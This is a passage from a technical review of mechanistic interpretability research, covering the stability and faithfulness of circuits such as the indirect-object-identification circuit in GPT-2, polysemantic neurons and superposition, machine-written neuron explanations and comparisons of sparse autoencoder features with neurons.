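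The original account is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Its researchers patched and ablated attention heads in GPT-2 Small, working backwards from the output, and proposed that several types of head do the task together. When the model reaches the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first one. Induction heads detect the same repetition by a longer route, with the help of previous-token heads, which copy information about each word to the word after it. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and turn later heads away from that name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. In short, the circuit finds all the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. (There are also backup name movers, which matter mainly when researchers remove the others.)

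The main evidence that the circuit is sufficient comes from running it with everything outside it held at average values and comparing its logit difference with the full model's. The logit difference is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) repeated this test in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* and found a logit difference of 3.48 for the full model and 3.12 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness, which is its logit difference divided by the model's, was 0.90.

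### Prompts that should break the circuit

Nainani and colleagues then wrote prompts on which the proposed algorithm should fail. "DoubleIO" prompts add a sentence, such as "Mary was happy", so that both names appear twice and discarding repeated names leaves neither. "TripleIO" prompts mention Mary three times, so discarding the most repeated name would leave John, the wrong answer. GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name on about 89% of the DoubleIO prompts.

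| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which holds everything outside the circuit at average values and so removes most of the connections into the duplicate-token and induction heads. Only the second "John", which is always the wrong answer, can still reach these heads, so they can't flag "Mary" as repeated even when it is. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names, which makes the model's prediction less certain.

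When the researchers ran a new search on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads again. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The claim that these heads do the task therefore held up, but not the claim that they do it by discarding repeated names. Each alteration was mild, adding only a sentence or two to the same template.

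uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, kept the original kind of prompt and looked for the cases where the circuit departs furthest from the model. They combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical. They did the same for two other published circuits, one for completing the documentation of a Python function and one for choosing a year later than a given year.

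The IOI circuit's divergence averaged 5.15, with a maximum of 14.64. If the model gave a name a probability of 100%, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave it only about 0.6%. The average is high partly because the replacement activations came from prompts with different places and objects, while the original test data changed only the names. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and this pattern was even clearer in earlier runs that used one fixed replacement prompt. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The data contained only eight objects, so there may be other exceptions that nobody has looked for.

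The circuit for years held up much better. Its divergence averaged 2.09, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Sensitivity to prompts therefore differs between circuits, and a single good average doesn't show how sensitive a particular circuit is.

### Consistency and specificity in six tasks

Li and Subramani made the most systematic comparison of components and neurons. They applied two attribution methods to five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using 1,000 examples of each of six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of a science exam.

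For each example $i$, they took the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S_P$, consists of the parts that appear in at least $P$% of the example circuits. They then measured how much of a typical example's circuit the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, E, F} and {A, G, H, I}. At $P = 50$, the task's circuit is {A, B}, because only these parts appear in at least half of the examples. It covers 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4 of the example circuits, which averages to a Reuse@50 of about 0.42.

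The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with those of other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ from ablating the circuit for task $B$, the gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 35 on average, the gap is 25 points. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit does.

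| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, relevance method | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Components were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of neurons. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they set the ablated parts to their average activation instead of zero.

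At least in the Gemma models, high reuse of components was almost guaranteed. These models have 26 MLP blocks, and integrated gradients filled nearly all of the 24 places in each example's circuit with them. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22. For the same reason, circuits for different tasks contain mostly the same blocks, which explains their lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Earlier researchers had found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for a colour task, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Shared components alone are weak evidence of a shared algorithm, since Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and science questions.

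Low neuron reuse is a bigger problem for neuron-level claims. In a typical example, more than 95% of the selected neurons appeared in fewer than half of the other examples. The few recurring neurons still mattered for most tasks, as the necessity scores show. The exceptions were IOI and Boolean logic, on which some models were barely better than chance.

The specificity result may also partly reflect prompt format. Each task had its own format, so neurons that seem specific to addition could be specific to prompts that look like "Compute: 47 + 63 =". Format can't be the whole explanation, because the colour questions and the science exams all offer lettered options, yet their circuits shared almost no neurons.

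Changing the attribution method would usually change the reported set of components more than changing the task would. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.23, not much above the 0.16 already mentioned for neurons. The component circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features, which might be more natural units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. In Gemma-2-2B, features had a mean reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components on every task. The addition task accounted for most of the features' advantage over neurons. Features were about as specific as neurons, though the feature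 circuits needed only about a tenth as many units.

On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each example made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. A search that keeps only recurring features could therefore discard the ones needed for the task.

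### A new sample, a new wording or a single prompt

Low agreement between examples could come from noise in the search, from the model using different parts for different prompts, or from the way researchers score agreement. Méloux et al. and Wu et al. tried to separate these causes.

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect, and with a fast gradient-based approximation it often exceeded the average. Averaging over $n$ prompts divides this spread by $\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 prompts the typical error in the average would be about 5% for the exact effects and 10% or more for the approximate ones. Errors of this size mainly affect whether connections near the cutoff are included.

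Averaged over three models and three tasks, circuits from different bootstrap samples had a Jaccard index of 0.561, well below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit. But many of these circuits worked poorly, and on average they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. In one comparison of search settings, the IOI circuits for a small Llama model had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time. In a circuit this small, replacing two of six connections lowers the index to 0.5. The low overlap is a reason to be cautious about common search settings, but it doesn't show that a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour would be equally unstable.

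A better score, such as Wu and colleagues' conductance, removes some of the noise. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in two steps, by 0.1 and then by 0.9, and the output's slope is 10 during the first step and 0 during the second. The true effect is $10 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9 = 1$, which equals the conductance. Integrated gradients average the two slopes and give a score of 5, so they would rank this activation above one with a steady effect of 3. The size of such errors varies from prompt to prompt, which plausibly makes averages across prompts less stable.

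Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They used four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, and subject-verb agreement. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and were about equally faithful. But a better score can't remove the variation in the exact effects.

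Rewording a prompt can change which circuit is found. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that expressed the same task in different templates. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. Random noise would not divide the prompts so neatly by template. Wu and colleagues found template-dependent circuits for all three tasks in both models they examined. They also cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues that found the same dependence with another search method.

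They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most of their weights at zero, hoping that such models would have to reuse one circuit. As the number of non-zero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks.

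Wu and colleagues credit Méloux and colleagues with first observing that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically. But in the 2026 version of that study, the average index was much higher for paraphrased prompts (0.799) than for bootstrap samples (0.561). The two averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, the ones for which Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups. The studies may also have measured different things, because if each dataset mixes several wordings, the average circuit can stay stable even though individual wordings use different parts.

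The variation between single prompts is partly an artefact of the score. Let $Q_{\text{model}}$ be the change in the model's output measure between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ the same change when only the circuit can respond. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| .$$

Unfaithfulness is the absolute difference between the change in the circuit's output and the change in the model's, divided by the size of the model's change. If the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the model's changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the difference is still 0.05, but unfaithfulness is 5. On one prompt in the study, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. Extreme values like this usually occurred on prompts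 where the model's response was close to zero, even though the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

On prompts where the model responds weakly, a circuit of fixed size also really does capture a smaller share of the total contribution, because the most important connections contribute less while the many minor ones contribute about as much as usual. Division by a small number can't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, since KL divergence doesn't divide by the size of the model's response.

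### Can different circuits do the same thing?

Wu and colleagues' conclusion assumes that circuits with different connections work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

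Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, they had an average Jaccard index of 0.366. But circuits from repeated searches within one band, each on newly drawn words, had an index of only 0.385, so most of the difference was not due to word frequency.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing connections do. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Connections specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as a full circuit. When the researchers swapped internal activations between bands, the model gave the answer that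 belonged to the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time.

Their explanation is that the model has several redundant routes for the same computation. The search removes connections one at a time, and once it has removed one route, it has to keep another. Small differences in the data determine which route remains.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. They found that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

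This study doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because it varied the words and kept the template fixed. But it shows that low overlap isn't enough to establish that a model uses different mechanisms. The same tests could settle the matter for templates:

| Test | If the mechanisms differ | If only the selected connections differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search within one template | Repeats agree far more than searches on different templates | Repeats disagree almost as much |
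| Run one template's circuit on another template | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy holds up |
| Add one template's own connections to a shared core | They help mainly that template | They help all templates |
| Swap activations between templates | The answer often breaks down | The answer follows the swapped-in activation |

These tests have to keep only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, and Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

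By the test in the top row, Wu and colleagues' verb-agreement result suggests different mechanisms. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. A single case can't show how common such failures are. Chen and colleagues' erasure experiments also suggest different mechanisms for factual recall, since erasing the neurons for one wording often left recall intact for other wordings. For IOI, Nainani and colleagues found the same heads again, which suggests a shared mechanism, at least when the change is an inserted sentence. Whether the located set changes probably depends on how much the prompt is reworded.

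Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun scored every connection in Gemma-2-2B for each type and measured the rank correlation between the scores for different types. Comparing all the scores avoids the problem of small changes moving connections across a cutoff for importance.

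Grouping types with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, including problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 types formed a single family, so the number of addition circuits in this model depends on the threshold. For some pairs of lengths, reversing the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the order of the operands does not affect the sum. This fits with the model handling longer-first and longer-second problems differently, but the evidence is only a correlation. In Makou and colleagues' larger models, by contrast, word frequency had little effect on accuracy or function.

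### Scoring neurons over a whole domain

If single prompts give unstable results, one option is to score neurons on as many tokens as possible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, propose a way to do this without gradients. If $a_j$ is a neuron's activation, $\mathbf v_j$ its output vector and $\mathbf y$ the output of its MLP block, the neuron's score on one token is

$$e_j = a_j\,\frac{\mathbf v_j \cdot \mathbf y}{\lVert \mathbf y \rVert}.$$

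This measures how far the neuron pushes the block's output in the direction it actually takes. Unlike the score in the original hallucination-neuron study, it is negative for a neuron that pushes the other way. Wang and colleagues then rank neurons by a cautious estimate of the average, which for a large number of observations $n$ is approximately

$$\bar e_j - 1.645\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation across tokens. They can also exclude neurons that rank highly on ordinary Wikipedia text, since these probably support language in general.

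In Qwen3-4B, zeroing the top 1% of neurons in each MLP block, about 3,500 in total, chosen on one set of programming problems, lowered accuracy on those problems from 82% to 3% and on a second programming benchmark from 84% to 1%. Accuracy on two mathematics tests fell by 9 and 12 points, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test was unaffected. In a model with 32 billion parameters, suppressing neurons chosen on one mathematics test lowered accuracy on another from 80% to 14%. So the selected neurons were important on new prompts from the same domain. Attention channels chosen in the same way were much less specific.

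Some of the damage may be narrower than a loss of programming ability. In a test without the Wikipedia filter, suppressing five neurons per MLP block lowered accuracy on the second programming benchmark to zero but left it at 74% on the first. The model could still write working Python, so the neurons may affect something like how it formats its answers to the second benchmark.

The method was most selective with all 378 programming problems and gave erratic results with smaller samples. Scoring only the first token of each answer, instead of every token, shrank the drop on the original problems from 79 points to 12.

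But the ranking rewards consistency less than its name, Residual Alignment for Consistency Estimation, suggests, because the penalty for variation shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose one neuron scores 2 on half of 10,000 tokens and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.95 on every token. The first averages 1, with a penalty of only about 0.016, so it ranks above the steady neuron. A domain-wide ranking can therefore find a set of neurons that is important across a domain even if the model uses different members of the set on different prompts, as Li and Subramani's low reuse figures suggest it does.

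## What does it mean for a claim that one neuron responds to many things?

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This is one possible reason why a set of neurons can seem to have a clear role on one set of prompts but not on another, and why removing the set can damage behaviours that the researcher wasn't studying. It has also led many researchers to study other units instead of neurons.

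### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as whether the topic is law. The model represents it as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the model represents more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap.

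Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three features with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf d_{\text{law}} = (0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad \mathbf d_{\text{cooking}} = (0.5,\ -0.87),\qquad \mathbf d_{\text{chess}} = (-1,\ 0).$$

Each feature's direction consists of two numbers, the activations of neurons 1 and 2 when that feature is present. In many current models, activations can be negative. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and treating a negative result as zero. On a text about law, the reading for law is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The dot products for cooking and chess are both −0.5, which become zero, so the model treats those features as absent.

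This works perfectly when only one feature is present. A text about both law and cooking produces the activations (1, 0), and each feature reads at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and each feature reads as zero. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together.

| Text | Neurons 1 and 2 | Reading, both neurons intact | Neuron 1 ablated | Neuron 2 ablated |
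|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.5, 0.87 | Law 1 | Law 0.75 | Law 0.25, cooking 0.25 |
| Cooking | 0.5, −0.87 | Cooking 1 | Cooking 0.75 | Law 0.25, cooking 0.25 |
| Chess | −1, 0 | Chess 1 | Nothing | Chess 1 |

A researcher who tests this model only on law and chess will find that neuron 1 is positive on every law text and negative on every chess text, so it looks like a law neuron. Cooking prompts would correct this, because they activate it just as much as law does. Ablating neuron 1 weakens law and cooking by a quarter each and wipes out chess, the researcher's contrast topic. Ablating neuron 2 leaves chess intact but makes law and cooking indistinguishable, so neither ablation removes law alone.

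In a layer with 9,216 neurons, the width of Gemma-2 2B's MLP blocks, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.01 in size, compared with 0.5 in the example. Such a layer could hold many more features than it has neurons with little interference, but each feature would involve many neurons, and each neuron would be involved in many features.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that facts have to share neurons. Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 neurons but learned from roughly 2 trillion tokens of text, so it probably knows more facts than it has neurons. This shows that neurons are shared, but not that they are polysemantic, since a neuron that is active for every capital city has a single coherent role. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. If a model used two neurons to represent just two features, with the directions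 (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both neurons would respond to both features even though the two directions are orthogonal.

If each feature is spread across many units, many different groups of units should carry some information about it, as random neurons did in the hallucination studies. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found that about ten selected entries of a model's hidden states were enough to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fairly well. Random sets of the same size did worse but still carried some of the signal.

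### A different meaning in each dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron label that failed on a wider range of text. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given neuron and source, they then read the ten sentences that activated the neuron most.

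On Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who had used only one of these sources could have confidently mislabeled the neuron.

To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-activating set or a random one. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The paper reports 25 annotated neurons, but its counts for the separate sources also add up to 25, so each neuron was probably counted once for every source it was annotated on, and the average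 would then come from far fewer than 25 neurons.

The "neurons" in this result are entries in the final layer's output vector, at a special token that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence, so the result is also not direct evidence about MLP neurons. Random directions in the same space produced patterns just as often, in 82% of sets, so the illusion comes at least partly from reading top examples. Sentences on similar topics lie close together in BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each source occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out a different group of neighbours in each.

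Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. For 915 common tokens, they tested whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources. This is far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships found in one source did not hold in all four.

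*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise warns that top-activating examples can't be the only evidence for what a model's basic units are.

### Testing machine-written explanations

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on text that activated them. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then computing the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, a score that only about 0.6% of the neurons reached.

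For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also collected other text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the explanation. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the phrases that fit its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the text that activated the neuron (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. When they paired explanations with random neurons, it was zero. One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

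The test counts any activation above zero as a response, so some of the errors may be weak activations that hardly affect the model. But the original score could easily miss errors because it used only ten text excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error will lower the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. Among the 300 explanations, a higher GPT-4 score didn't predict a higher F1 score.

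Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explained neurons affect the model's answers. In one type of task, the model completed a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers patched in activations from the same sentence with "2000" in place of "2023". If the patched neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, times and places, and the researchers patched growing shares of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose explanations best matched the concept.

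On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones, though they did somewhat better on numbers. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept had much larger effects on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So some neurons carried the concepts, but the explanations were poor at identifying them. Even the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

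### Newer explanations, and how to score them

Studies score explanations in many ways, and most of the scores miss similar errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets and test images that show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Share of activating images it covers | Share of images it covers that activate the neuron | Jaccard index |
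|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reading only top-activating examples amounts to using the first score, which can't tell "pet" from "animal", while the second score can't tell "pet" from "dog". The researchers designed a test for each of these failures. A good score should fall when they randomly remove half of a concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, and when they add false labels, making it too broad. Of 18 scores from the literature and standard statistics, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the Jaccard index and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed, though, when they computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, as in the original GPT-4 score.

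Some newer methods produce several explanations for each neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that the OpenAI project had labelled "possibly monosemantic", the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

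The method always makes five clusters, so it can't be used to count a neuron's meanings. Its scores are also modest. The researchers used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, to measure how well a neuron's activation separates new text that fits a description from ordinary text. The average description scored 0.65, compared with 0.52 for descriptions borrowed from other neurons. The best of each neuron's five scored 0.85, but picking the best inflates the result, since the best of five borrowed descriptions scored 0.65. AUROC is also one of the scores that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

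In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of meanings vary. Their system splits a draft explanation into separate conditions, clusters them, and rewrites one explanation per cluster up to five times to improve its score. They applied it to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models.

| Model | Average meanings per neuron | Correlation of predicted and real activations |
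|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges are across layers. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in activation, and 0.39 for about 15%, so even several explanations leave most of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained. Rewriting raised the correlations by 0.05 to 0.10, though part of that gain may come from choosing the best-scoring of up to 40 candidates.

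The counts of meanings are less reliable than the correlations. The system counts clusters of descriptions, which can overlap. In Llama, it gave one neuron six explanations, all about programming code, such as unfinished code and the "#" that begins a comment. A person might call that one broad meaning. The most frequently active neurons are also a biased sample, because a neuron that responds to more things tends to be active more often.

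How much text does it take to choose an explanation safely? Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived error bounds. If a researcher compares $K$ candidate concepts on $n$ random examples and scores them by accuracy, then with probability $1-\delta$ every score is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

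of its true value. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.02. For AUROC, the bound also depends on how common the concept is. If it appears in one example per thousand, the margin grows to about 0.73, which is useless for a score that runs from 0 to 1. The bounds are cautious, so the real error may be smaller, but rare concepts clearly need much more data or a different score.

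Their experiments use image models, though the mathematics also applies to text. They also propose repeating the search on bootstrap samples and reporting a set of possible concepts instead of one. Neither step protects against what happened with neuron 221, because the bounds assume that the examples come from the same source as the text the explanation will be applied to. More Quora questions would not have shown what activates the neuron in novels.

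### Are neurons the wrong unit?

If features are directions across many neurons, researchers might do better to study the directions themselves, which sparse autoencoders are meant to recover. From a layer's activations $\mathbf h$, the autoencoder computes feature activations $\mathbf f$ and a reconstruction $\mathbf h'$:

$$\mathbf f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf h + \mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathbf h' = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf f + \mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

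In the example with law, cooking and chess, an ideal autoencoder would learn one feature for each of the three directions. Setting the law feature to zero would remove law and leave cooking and chess intact, which ablating a single neuron cannot do.

Chen and colleagues compared features with neurons on factual recall in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using facts from ParaRel. Ablating the selected features of the residual stream after the MLP block lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85% of its original value, roughly 1.9 times as much as ablating the selected neurons. Ablating a single top feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as ablating a single neuron. The features were also easier to explain. GPT-4o-mini's predictions of their activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real values, four times the figure for neurons.

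The researchers chose five relations, found the features and neurons associated with them, and tested whether these respond only to facts about those relations. They varied the share of such facts in the input from 0% to 100%. The features' average activation rose with the share. The neurons were already active at 0% and their activation changed little, as one would expect if they also respond to other facts.

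This is good evidence that features separate facts better than neurons do, but the ablation results exaggerate the contrast. The residual stream contains the contributions of attention heads and earlier layers as well as the MLP neurons, so features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison. Their effect was about 10% smaller, still well above that of neurons. One feature's direction can also involve thousands of neurons, so ablating it may disturb the model much more than ablating one neuron. Finally, the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing $\mathbf h$ with $\mathbf h'$ can lower the answer's probability even when no feature is removed.

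Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons. They asked how many units a circuit needs to reproduce a model's behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" instead of "has". They selected units on 300 sentence pairs per template and tested them on 40 others.

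They measured faithfulness much as in the test of the IOI circuit, but subtracted a baseline from both the circuit's logit difference and the model's. The baseline, $m(\varnothing)$, is the logit difference with every unit of the kind being tested at its average. A second measure, completeness, uses $m(\bar C)$, the logit difference that remains with only the circuit's units at their averages. If $m(M)$ is the full model's logit difference, then

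$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain when the circuit is removed. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Since the circuit contains only MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running during the test, so the 200 neurons don't do the task alone.

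Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than features for two reasons. First, some used the entries of the MLP block's output vector instead of its neurons, which required circuits about 100 times as large. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training, but nothing similar applies to the output vector's entries. Second, earlier studies selected units with integrated gradients. With that method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features, but the gap closed when Arora and colleagues used a relevance method instead. In two Gemma-2 models, circuits of neurons were again far smaller than circuits of output entries and competitive with circuits of features.

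They then traced how Llama answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons for this question, picked out 23 with meaningful machine-written descriptions, and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit their labels. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. This is a strong causal result for a single neuron, though the labelled neurons make up only 9% of those that mattered for the Dallas question.

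The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured how strongly and selectively a unit responds to facts, while Arora and colleagues measured how few units a task requires. A small circuit can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons. In the example with two neurons, neuron 1 alone can distinguish law from chess, so it would be a perfect circuit for a test with only those two topics, but it would fail if the test included cooking.

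A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so the features it finds depend partly on the size the researcher chose. A specific feature can also take over some of a general feature's cases, so that the general one unexpectedly fails to activate on them. Arora and colleagues point out that learned features can therefore be polysemantic too. In Li and Subramani's six tasks, features were only about as specific as neurons.

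Neither study shows whether the units keep their meaning on new kinds of text. Arora and colleagues' held-out sentences follow the same templates as those used for selection, and they extended their Dallas example only to questions of the same form. Chen and colleagues test selectivity on different mixtures of facts, but all the facts come from ParaRel. They report that erasing private information carried over to reworded questions better when done through features than through neurons, which is encouraging for features. But rewording a question about the same fact is a much smaller change than moving from Quora questions to novels, which altered the apparent meaning of neuron 221.

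## Why do patching and ablation disagree?

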